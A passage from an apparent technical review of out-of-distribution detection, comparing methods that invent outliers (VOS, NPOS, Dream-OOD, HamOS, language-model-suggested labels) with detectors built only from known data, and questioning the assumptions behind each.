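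A developer cannot measure the distance to unknowns that have not arrived, but can check whether a detector generalises within the collection by training on some kinds of outlier and testing on the others. Ye and colleagues did this with clothing. A developer who repeated their test before deployment would discover that training on shirts makes boots harder to detect, but only if the collection contained boots. Ye and colleagues also prove that the number of examples needed to estimate the difference between two detectors' detection rates to within $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of anomalies among the examples. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many examples. The proof assumes that the anomalies in the test are representative of those the detector will meet, and the developer needed the same assumption when choosing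 outliers for training.

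## Experiments that train on invented unknowns

A developer who cannot collect suitable outliers can generate them from a description of the unknowns. As with collected outliers, the network learns to rank inputs by $p_{\text{aux}}/p_{\text{in}}$, where $p_{\text{aux}}$ is now the density of the generator's output. Choosing a generator therefore means assuming something about the unknowns, even when the generator uses only known data.

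### Points at the edge of each class

In *VOS* (short for virtual outlier synthesis), Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) generate outliers inside the network instead of as images. The network's second-to-last layer turns each object into a list of numbers, its features. Du and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a multivariate bell curve, with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. They estimate both from 1,000 examples per class, draw 10,000 random points from each curve, and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier. They then train the network to give known objects negative energy and virtual outliers positive energy.

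The least likely of 10,000 draws lies about four standard deviations from the mean when there is a single feature, well away from ordinary examples. With 1,000 independent features, an ordinary draw lies about 31.6 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 10,000 only about 34. A virtual outlier can then be barely more unusual than a known object, so a small error in the fitted curve could put it among the known data.

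The main tests used object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects and classifies each one. The known classes were the 20 in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and the unknowns were other objects from COCO, a similar collection.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| Known features with added noise | 68.0% |
| Images from a generative network | 83.7% |
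| Random noise in feature space | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs | 90.2% |

Training on the outliers VOS invents worked almost as well as training on real photographs, but training on random noise gave nearly half of VOS's improvement over the energy score. VOS lowered the FPR95 from 56.9% to 47.5%, so the detector still accepted almost half the unknown objects. In a driving model trained on ten kinds of road object, VOS accepted 44% of the unknowns from COCO, compared with 60% for the energy score.

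### Dropping the bell curve

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) does not assume that the features of a class follow a bell curve, since they may not. It uses distances between known examples instead. The method, NPOS, finds the known examples farthest from their neighbours in feature space, adds random noise to each one several times, and keeps the noisy copy farthest from the known data.

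Tao and colleagues say that NPOS makes no assumption about how the known features are distributed. It still needs one about the unknowns. In the underlying theory, the developer picks a density $\beta$ such that 5% of known data fall at or below it, and the unknowns have the density

$$p_{\text{aux}}(x)=\begin{cases}p_{\text{in}}(x)/0.05 & \text{if } p_{\text{in}}(x)\le\beta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

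The ratio of the invented outliers' density to $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is 20 where known data are rare and zero everywhere else. The best detector for these unknowns therefore flags low-density features, as it would for uniformly scattered anomalies. The invented outliers contain no new information about the unknowns, although they may help the network learn a tighter boundary around the known data.

Tao and colleagues tested NPOS by further training CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions on 400 million pairs collected online. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known data, NPOS had an average FPR95 of 5.8%, compared with 19.2% for VOS. Part of this difference came from a better classification loss, since VOS averaged 15.1% with the same loss. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, NPOS averaged 37.9% and VOS with the better loss averaged 41.3%, but NPOS was about seven percentage points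 worse on both scene collections, SUN and Places.

The noise can also move a point in the wrong direction. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a system that learns new classes over time, points out that some of the generated outliers may lie within the training data.

### Turning points into pictures

A virtual point enters the network near its end, so it cannot directly train the earlier layers to detect relevant features in an image. A developer also cannot inspect it. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with Dream-OOD, which generates whole images.

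Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, represents a class name such as "jellyfish" as a list of numbers. Du and colleagues train an image network whose features for jellyfish photographs lie close to those numbers. They then pick points at the sparse edge of the known features, much as NPOS does, and give each point to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name. A point slightly beyond the edge produces something like a strange jellyfish, and one much farther out produces an unrelated object. They generate 1,000 pictures per class and train a classifier to separate them from the known images.

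The table shows the FPR95 for networks trained on CIFAR-100.

| Unknowns | Energy score | VOS | NPOS | Dream-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 84.9% | 78.5% | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| Textures | 78.7% | 75.4% | 35.2% | 46.6% |
| Scenes from LSUN | 81.8% | 59.1% | 56.3% | 24.3% |
| Scenes from iSUN | 73.6% | 72.5% | 51.7% | 1.1% |
| Scenes from Places | 82.1% | 84.6% | 79.1% | 70.9% |

Dream-OOD had the best average, 40.3% against 46.7% for NPOS, but it accepted five times as many house numbers. The choice of generator affected both which unknowns the detector caught and how many. On 100 ImageNet classes, Dream-OOD averaged 38.8%, compared with 41.2% for ReAct, which uses no outliers and instead limits unusually large internal signals in a trained network.

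Du and colleagues also tested listing the unknowns by name. They had Stable Diffusion generate pictures of the 900 ImageNet classes outside the 100 known ones, and trained on those instead. The AUROC was 87.8%, lower than both the 92.0% for Dream-OOD and the 89.5% for the energy score without any outliers. On CIFAR-100, pictures made from other class names did help, raising the AUROC from 77.1% to 85.9%, but Dream-OOD reached 90.2%. Du and colleagues argue that the most useful outliers lie at the boundary of the known data, where they are hard to describe in words. A large list of ordinary objects may contain few such cases.

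### Exploring the space between classes

Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticise the earlier methods for sampling too narrowly. In their plots of network features, some VOS outliers lie inside known classes and the NPOS outliers bunch together. Their method, HamOS, is based on the assumption that the most useful outliers lie between known classes.

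For each class, HamOS starts at the midpoints between that class and its nearest neighbours. It then uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling technique that treats a point as a moving particle. The particle gets a random push and travels across feature space, tending toward places far from both classes. The method rejects any move into a region that is too dense with known data. Each stop along the path becomes an outlier, so one path can supply outliers both near the known data and far from it.

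HamOS had an FPR95 of 10.5% on CIFAR-10, against 14.4% for NPOS, and 46.7% on CIFAR-100, against 49.6% for the best competitor, CIDER. (Li and Zhang describe these gains as 27% and 6%, which are relative reductions.) CIDER trains on known data with the same loss as HamOS but adds no outliers, so comparing the two gives a good idea of what the outliers contribute. HamOS's FPR95 was lower than CIDER's by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet.

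VOS, NPOS and HamOS place their outliers relative to features the network has learned from known classes. If the network gives a deer the same features as a pedestrian, an outlier outside the pedestrian region does not represent the deer. Further training may change the features enough to separate the two, but there is no particular reason to expect the generated outliers to cause that change.

### Extending a collection

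A developer who already has some real outliers can use them as a starting point. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, take a share of the collected images and alter their pixels to make the network more confident that they are known. For an outlier $x$, they look for a change $\delta$ of limited size that maximises the outlier loss:

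$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell_{\text{OE}}\big(f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Suppose the road classifier sees a photograph of a sofa and gives its three classes shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. The outlier loss is about 1.12, close to its minimum of 1.10, so training on the photograph would change the network little. If a slight change to the pixels raises one share to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others, the loss rises to about 2.03. Training on the altered photograph then pushes the network to give it more equal shares too.

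Zhu and colleagues report a lower average FPR95 than competing methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When they reduced the number of outliers, their method still outperformed methods that only select outliers from the collection. They also prove that, for two classes with bell-shaped distributions and a linear classifier, moving the outliers closer to the known data lowers an upper bound on missed detections.

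The assumption is that the missing unknowns lie close to the collected ones, in the direction of the known data. The limit on $\delta$ keeps an altered sofa recognisable as a sofa, so the method can produce unknowns similar to those already collected, but it would not produce a cow from furniture photographs.

### Asking a language model for names

CLIP allows a developer to add an unknown class without any pictures of it. The model scores how well an image matches any piece of text, so the developer can add the word "horse" to the labels of the road classifier. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask a language model to suggest such words. The suspicion check compares the image with both sets of labels. An image counts as familiar if

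$$\max_{\text{known}}(\text{share})-0.25\,\max_{\text{suggested}}(\text{share})$$

is high. Suppose CLIP, when it must choose among the three road labels, gives a cow a 60% share for pedestrian. If "horse" then takes 70% of the total, pedestrian drops to 18%, and the score falls from 0.6 to about zero. The detector flags the cow although nobody listed cows.

Cao and colleagues found real cases of this. With ten ImageNet classes as the known data, the language model produced the label "submarine", and CLIP matched photographs of steam locomotives to that label. Prompts for things that look like the known classes worked better than prompts for unrelated or dissimilar things.

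The researchers asked for 500 names in far-OOD tests and in tests within a single category, such as birds, and for three names per known class in near-OOD tests. They also ran CLIP with the true names of the test classes, which a developer would not normally have. The table compares the resulting FPR95 with that of MCM, which uses only the known labels.

| Test | Known labels only | Suggested names | True names |
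|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet against scenes from Places | 44.7% | 30.2% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet against textures | 57.9% | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| Near-OOD: similar ImageNet classes | 11.2% | 9.1% | 0.2% |
| New kinds of bird, car, food and pet | 68.7% | 60.5% | 40.0% |

The suggested names gave nearly half of the possible improvement on scenes, but only about a fifth on similar ImageNet classes and almost none on textures. CLIP could recognise many of the textures when given the right words, so the poor result on textures was mainly due to the suggested names.

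The procedure removes suggestions that match known classes, but not those that match hidden test classes. Cao and colleagues say that nobody can expect the list to contain the true classes, since unknowns in real use are too varied. This argument is less convincing for some of their tests. The pet dataset has only 37 breeds, 19 of them hidden, and a list of 500 breeds would very probably include some of the hidden ones. This overlap isn't cheating, because the language model doesn't see the hidden names, but it means the result may not carry over to unknowns that are harder to name.

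The developer also has to choose a prompt for far, near or fine-grained unknowns, which requires knowing roughly what to expect. When Cao and colleagues used the far-OOD prompt for every task, the method still beat MCM in most cases.

### Ten thousand words from a dictionary

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, come closer to listing everything. They take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words, and keep the 10,000 whose meanings are farthest from the known classes as "negative labels". Their method treats an image as suspicious if the known labels account for only a small share of its total similarity to all the labels.

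With ImageNet as the known data, using 10,000 distant words reduced the average FPR95 from 43.9% for MCM to 25.4%. Choosing the 10,000 words at random gave 34.7%, so about half of the gain came from having many words and the rest from selecting distant ones.

Jiang and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why more negative labels should help. Suppose a known image has a 1% chance of matching each negative label, an unknown image has a 1.5% chance, and the matches are independent. With 1,000 labels, known images average 10 matches and unknown images average 15, and a detector that accepts 95% of known images also accepts about 52% of unknown ones. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 150, and a detector that still accepts 95% of known images accepts only 0.3% of unknown ones.

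Real words are not independent, and only a limited number are useful. The measured FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 labels to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 26.6% with 20,000 and 31.7% with 50,000. As the list grows, it includes words closer to the known classes, and images of those classes start to match them. A longer list therefore causes more false alarms, or more missed detections once the developer adjusts the threshold to compensate. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes some remaining errors to bias from simple selection rules that misrepresent how words are related, and reports better results after correcting for it. *NegAS* (2026) extends negative labels to object detection, using a language model to propose the words.

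Overlap with the test classes is likely here too. ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, so when the unknowns are ImageNet classes, their names are among the candidates. Jiang and colleagues describe a filter that removes words close to the known classes, but none that removes the names of test classes. The largest gain was on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, where the FPR95 fell from 32.2% to 1.9%. On textures it fell from 58.5% to 43.6%, a much better result than with the language model's suggestions. This may be because the candidates include adjectives, since the texture categories have names such as "striped" and "dotted".

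The filter tends to discard "zebra" when "horse" is a known class, which might be expected to harm near-OOD detection, but the results show no consistent pattern. With ten ImageNet classes known and twenty similar ones unknown, the FPR95 fell only from 6.0% to 5.1%, but with the roles reversed it fell from 13.0% to 4.6%. Cao and colleagues measured 5.0% and 17.4% for MCM on the same two tests, so differences of about a point between methods mean little.

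### Outliers written as text

A language model can write complete examples when the inputs are text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* uses Llama 3 70B to write the outliers and trains a smaller model to sort texts into two known classes and a third class for everything else. For near-OOD data, the prompt contains examples of the known texts. For far-OOD data, Llama first writes a few examples from a different domain, then uses them as a guide to write more.

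The known texts were online comments labelled as toxic or not, and chatbot conversations labelled as harmful or not. The table gives the FPR95. Its third column shows the best result from four scores that use no outliers, and its last column shows the result of training on real texts of the kind used in the test.

| Known texts | Unknown texts | No outliers | Invented outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
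| Comments | Maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments | Programming problems | 80.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Comments | Other toxic statements | 83.8% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Conversations | Maths problems | 24.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Conversations | Programming problems | 34.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Conversations | Two other kinds of harm | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Conversations | Two further kinds of harm | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

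Invented outliers worked as well as real ones when the unknowns were mathematics or code. They still helped considerably on near-OOD texts, but the detector accepted more than half of the conversations about other kinds of harm. In one of the two near-OOD cases, accuracy on the known classes also fell from 83.5% to 68.9%. Training on real outliers lowered it too, to 73.5%, so part of the drop comes from the similarity between the known and unknown texts.

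Near-OOD outliers have to differ from the known data in the right respect. Almost any mathematics problem differs from an online comment in vocabulary, layout and subject, and a detector can use any of these differences. Conversations about two kinds of harm may differ only in subject, so an invented example with the wrong subject helps much less.

### Testing a generator outside its own assumption

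High scores on unknowns that fit the generator's assumption do not show that the detector can handle others. A stricter test would fix the generator first and then choose unknowns that break its assumption. For VOS, NPOS and HamOS, these could be images whose features fall inside a known class in a network trained without outliers. For the language-model methods, someone who has not seen the test data should write the prompts, and the unknowns should include things without an ordinary name, such as images from a faulty camera.

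The test should also use the same training on noise, or the same number of random words, as its baseline instead of no outliers at all. Random noise accounted for nearly half of the gain from VOS, and randomly chosen words for about half of the gain from negative labels. With no outliers as the baseline, these portions of the gain would be wrongly attributed to the description of the unknowns.

Some results suggest that detectors can generalise beyond the generator's output. The name "submarine" helped CLIP flag steam locomotives, and virtual points drawn from known classes helped detect real objects from new classes. But the locomotives are a single example, and they resemble submarines in shape, which is the property the prompt asked for. A larger test would remove the test classes from the list of names, along with their synonyms and close relatives, and measure how much of the gain remains.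 For the road detector, the developer could delete every animal from the list and count how many cows the detector still flags.

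## Experiments that use only known data

A developer who distrusts both collected and invented outliers can build an out-of-distribution score from only the trained network and its known data. Such a score can flag a cow only if the network responds differently to cows than to cars, trucks and pedestrians.

### Three scores and their assumptions

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the softmax score, which uses the largest softmax share, $\max_c e^{f_c(x)}/\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, where $f_c(x)$ is the raw output for class $c$. The method relies on this share being lower for unknowns than for known inputs, although it may be high for both. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the largest share averaged 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually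 got even larger shares. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC was only 61% when the unknowns were words from weblogs.

The assumption can fail badly for extreme inputs. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) attribute this to many networks being piecewise linear. An input moving steadily away from the training data eventually stays within one linear piece, where the gaps between the raw outputs usually keep growing. If outputs of 5, 1 and 0 become 10, 2 and 0, the largest share rises from 98% to 99.96%. Rashid and colleagues show the same behaviour in a network trained with outlier exposure. Pixel values have a fixed range, so this matters less for photographs than for measurements without an upper limit.

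Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, $E(x) = -\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, as a replacement. The two scores are related by

$$\log(\text{largest share}) = E(x) + \max_c f_c(x).$$

Known inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum output, so the two terms partly cancel in the softmax score. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had softmax scores of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

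The energy score relies on unknowns producing smaller raw outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of known inputs and that energy is aligned with their density. But training does not guarantee this link to density, because the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which do not determine the energy. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, energy reduced the average FPR95 over six kinds of unknown from 51.0% to 33.0%, but on textures the AUROC fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

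The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features instead of its outputs. The developer computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each known class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features vary within classes. For an input with features $z$, the suspicion score is

$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 within each class and another has a standard deviation of 1. An input 5 units from the nearest mean along the first feature scores 0.25, while one 5 units away along the second scores 25. Anyone using the score therefore assumes that unknowns lie far from every known class, and that a difference matters more in a direction where known inputs vary little.

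### What the features can separate

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that no such score measures whether an input came from another source. (The first author is Yucen Lily Li, not Sharon Li.) Scores based on features measure whether an input has unusual features, and scores based on outputs measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. An extended version of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, contains the experiments.

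In the simplest experiment, the researchers trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of known images correctly. They then tested it on images of dogs, whose features overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training did not require the network to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs, because it could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without them.

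Failure is easy to produce with only three classes, but the main experiments used four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They tested three sets of unknowns: images of textures, images of plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects from outside the 1,000 classes. For each combination of network and unknowns, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that separates known from unknown images using their features, and tested it on new images. Ordinary detectors are not trained on the unknowns, so the oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any detector could do with those features.

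Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder unknowns. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because the oracle is limited to a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more of them. The term does fit the dogs and cats, since no boundary of any shape can separate features that coincide.

### Choosing the right features

Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, in large part because most features are irrelevant to any particular unknown. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on known data, and the unknowns differ only by a shift of 3 in the first. A detector that adds up the squared distances over all 100 features has an AUROC of about 67%, because random variation in the other 99 hides the shift. A detector that uses only the first feature has an AUROC of 97%, but it does no better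 than guessing if the unknowns are shifted in the second feature instead.

Li and colleagues measured this effect in four real networks. They combined the features of known and unknown images, found the directions in which the combined data varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, and it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle in the two networks that were vision transformers.

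The selected features did not transfer. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist significantly worse. This is the most direct measurement of how much a detector depends on the unknowns, because the network, the known data and the formula all stayed the same. Only the unknowns used to choose the directions changed. (The researchers also used the unknowns to choose the number of directions, which makes the gain look a little larger, but they had only four numbers to choose from.)

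Some detectors are designed to discount irrelevant features using only known data. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts a distance computed without regard to class from the plain Mahalanobis distance, and ViM combines features with the network's raw outputs. Both helped with the older convolutional networks, but on the transformers they did about as well as the plain Mahalanobis score or worse.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 other tests on images, text and documents. A linear classifier trained on known and unknown examples had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and detectors built from only known data usually did worse. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unknowns, the gap was 0.001. For most near-OOD inputs, it was between 0.02 and 0.10. It was largest for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the classifier had an AUROC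 of 0.88 and the best of three ordinary detectors had 0.60.

Ordinary detectors do better in these results than in the ImageNet results, but their comparison with the trained classifier is not quite equal. The classifier used a summary of how the network reacts when parts of it are switched off, while two of the three detectors used the features directly. In one test, a detector beat the trained classifier. A developer also cannot assume that the gap grows as unknowns become more similar to the known data. Balachandran first reported such a trend and then retracted it, because the measure of similarity was based on how easily a detector found the unknowns. With an independent measure, the correlation almost disappeared.

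### Unsure is not the same as unfamiliar

Scores based on outputs can also flag a familiar input before an unknown one. When an ordinary road frame shows a car beside a truck, the classifier may split its probability equally between the two. If it gives a cow a 98% probability of being a pedestrian, the softmax score would flag the ordinary frame first.

Li and colleagues found both errors in networks trained on ImageNet. When the known data were limited to ImageNet photographs labelled as containing several objects, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. The networks made the opposite error on striped textures, which received as much confidence as known images, so detection of stripes was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknowns, the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

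The results for text were even worse. A language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another was right on 96% of known examples. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of known pairs, the detector also accepted about 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, as expected if it could not tell the two apart at all.

Some researchers try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which classifier is correct given limited data. They might train several networks and flag inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate, even though the unknowns remain. In their experiment with a three-class classifier, detection did get worse as the training set grew. But they modelled uncertainty only in the last layer, a linear layer that enough data can determine completely. Known data may never determine how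 a more flexible network behaves on other kinds of input, so networks could still disagree about cows no matter how many images of trucks they were trained on.

### Better density models can detect worse

A generative model avoids the confusion between classes because it models the known inputs. However, the likelihood-ratio argument implies that an accurate model of the known data need not make a good detector, and Li and colleagues give an extreme case. In their example, the known readings follow $N(0,1)$, the unknowns follow $N(2,1)$, and the developer models the known readings as $N(\mu,1)$. As $\mu$ falls from its correct value of 0 towards minus infinity, the model fits the known data increasingly badly, but the AUROC rises from 86% to 92% because the model comes closer to ranking the readings by value.

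The researchers found this pattern in ImageNet features too. The Mahalanobis score amounts to a density model with one bell curve per class. They gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which weights every direction equally. At each step, the model fitted the known data less well, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved.

Balachandran offers an explanation. If $\Delta$ is the average difference between the features of unknown and known inputs, $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the known data in direction $i$, and $s_i$ is the share of $\|\Delta\|^2$ in that direction, the Mahalanobis score separates the two groups by

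$$\|\Delta\|^2 \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\lambda_i},$$

while ordinary distance separates them by $\|\Delta\|^2\sum_i s_i$. Dividing by the variance gives most weight to directions where known inputs barely vary. In the cases Balachandran measured, 86% to 94% of the difference lay in the tenth of directions with the most variance, so the Mahalanobis score gave heavy weight to directions that contained mostly noise. Moving towards ordinary distance raised the AUROC in most cases, by up to 0.08, but lowered it slightly in a few. The better choice depends on where the unknowns differ, which the known data do not reveal.

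The problem persists in larger generative models. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, trained on ImageNet. It distinguished ImageNet from iNaturalist reasonably well but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on those images. A model that has learned how edges and surfaces usually look can apparently reproduce images of things it was never meant to recognise.

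A density model can also be too detailed. Li and colleagues imagine known data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is a hundred times rarer than a typical cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds will rate every dog as far more likely to be an unknown input than any cat. A developer who wants to detect other animals should model only "dog" and "cat", but choosing that level of detail already requires a view of what counts as unknown.

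### What scale improves

Larger networks trained on more data learn more features, and some of those may separate cows from pedestrians even if nobody planned for cows. Li and colleagues compared networks ranging from ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet, to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large one first trained on images from across the internet. With ImageNet-OOD as the unknowns, the FPR95 fell from 83% to 56% for the softmax score and from 85% to 45% for the largest raw output.

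That is a substantial improvement, but the detector still accepted nearly half the unknowns. The oracle's error fell slowly too, and was over 5% even for the largest network. The best ordinary detector performed much worse than the oracle at every size, and choosing features with knowledge of the unknowns closed much of that gap. This suggests that larger networks had more useful features, but that the detector had no way to tell which ones to use.

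### Detection from the name of the normal class

A far more encouraging result comes from CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions. Liznerski and colleagues used it to detect anomalies without any training images from the task. For each test image, they compared its match with two phrases, "a photo of a truck" (or whatever the normal class was) and "a photo of something". If $a$ is the image's similarity to the first phrase and $b$ its similarity to the second, the suspicion score is

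$$\frac{e^{100b}}{e^{100a}+e^{100b}}.$$

An image with similarities of 0.27 to "truck" and 0.24 to "something" scores about 5%. If the similarities are 0.20 and 0.23, it scores about 95%.

In each test, one class of a dataset was normal and the others were anomalies. The table gives the AUROC. The first column of results shows the best method trained from scratch, which in most cases used outliers.

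| Dataset | Best method trained from scratch | CLIP with two phrases | CLIP further trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Thirty ImageNet classes | 97.7% | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| Kinds of bird | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 87.7% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

The bird results are the most striking, because telling bird species apart is a near-OOD problem and general photographs had been of limited use as outliers. The detector had no list of other species, only the vague word "something" to describe the unknowns.

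The digits are the exception, because CLIP did only a little better than guessing on a task where much simpler networks are almost perfect. One plausible reason is that CLIP learned little about handwritten digits from captioned photographs on the web. If so, its success on birds depends on the web having many captioned photographs of them.

### Has pretraining already sampled the unknowns?

Pretraining is training on a large general dataset before a developer adapts the network to a particular task. If that dataset contains cows, an experiment with a road detector built on the network does not test learning from cars, trucks and pedestrians alone. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. The test anomalies may resemble images in the pretraining data, in which case the performance may not carry over to other anomalies.

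The clearest evidence for this comes from a comparison of 54 networks by Li and colleagues. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were generally better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. Among the most accurate networks, however, those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better at detection than others with nearly the same accuracy. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already trained on the kinds of object that were supposed to be unknown.

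Other evidence suggests that overlap explains less. Liznerski and colleagues point out that CLIP's developers compared its performance with and without the overlapping images and found little difference on average, so memorised test images are an unlikely explanation. But a network can learn nearly as much from a different photograph of the same species as from the test photograph itself, and removing overlapping images leaves most such photographs in place. *OODBench* (2026) compares a set of unusual images and objects with the training data of open models that handle both images and text. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that the overlap is no more than 5% for at least 90% of these models, so broad pretraining has evidently not covered everything.

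Even when a network has been trained on the classes the unknowns come from, a detector may fail to use what the network learned. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer to recognise CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The unknowns were new photographs from 30 ImageNet classes. Some networks had been pretrained with class labels and others, called self-supervised, without them. The table gives the AUROC for two networks of the same design.

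| Known data | Pretraining | Softmax score | Distance to nearest known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | With labels | 95.8% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Without labels (MoCo v2) | 69.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | With labels | 80.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Without labels (MoCo v2) | 49.2% | 100% |

The two networks classified known images from CIFAR-10 almost equally well, at 90.7% and 90.4%, so the difference did not show in their accuracy. Miyai and colleagues attribute it to how the networks arrange their features. Training with labels gathers each ImageNet class into a tight group, which tends to stay outside the regions that the new layer assigns to known classes. Training without labels scatters the images, and some fall inside those regions. CLIP had the same weakness when the researchers gave it a new final layer, with an AUROC of 61% on CIFAR-10.

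Measuring the distance to known features avoided the problem while still using only known data to build the detector. The perfect scores probably overstate how well this works, because CIFAR images are tiny photographs enlarged to match the size of the others, and blur alone may have been enough to distinguish them. When the known data was Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs, measuring distance raised the AUROC of MoCo v2 from 85% to 96% but made almost no difference for the network trained with labels.

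Pretraining therefore samples the unknowns in a weaker sense than outlier exposure does. It can show a network thousands of cows and teach it how they differ from people, but never marks cows as something to reject. The same network could support a farm robot for which cows are known and lorries are unknown. A developer who uses it doesn't have to choose outliers for the task, but relies on someone else's collection to contain the features that will matter. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes this risk as the "familiarity hypothesis", according to which detectors that use only familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose novelty the pretrained network does not represent.

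To measure how much the hidden sample contributes, researchers would have to pretrain one network with animals and another without them, match the two for size and accuracy, and test both on cows. None of the comparisons above does this. The comparison of 54 networks comes closest, but those networks also differed in design and other details of training.

### The wrong question or a hard one

Li and colleagues argue that detection is not inherently difficult, since a dog is clearly different from a car or a truck. They think the task is misspecified and that more elaborate scores will not fix it. They say researchers should instead estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

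The oracle result supports half of this claim. Once somebody has chosen the unknowns, a simple classifier can often detect them with features the network already has. But estimating the probability that Li and colleagues want also requires a distribution for the unknowns, which asking the right question does not supply. Their experiment showed that features chosen for one such distribution do badly on another.

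Developers of detectors can reply that known data have been a better guide than this argument suggests. *AP-OOD* (2026) uses no outliers and reports an average AUROC of 96.4% and an FPR95 of 16.3% for a text-summarisation model. Researchers have also improved older scores without using unknowns. In *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the Mahalanobis score had FPR95s of 58.2% and 31.3% for two similar networks tested on the same unknowns. The paper attributes much of this variation to the length of the feature vectors, which breaks the assumption that features follow a bell curve. It corrects this by rescaling the vectors. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) divides each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, which is chosen from the shape of the known data. This usually works better than a fixed rescaling.

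These results count against the strongest reading of Li and colleagues, that nothing useful can come from known data. A developer can find that a bell curve fits the known features badly, and correct the fit, without seeing any unknown inputs. But the correction does not establish whether unknown inputs differ from known ones in the directions that the corrected score emphasises.

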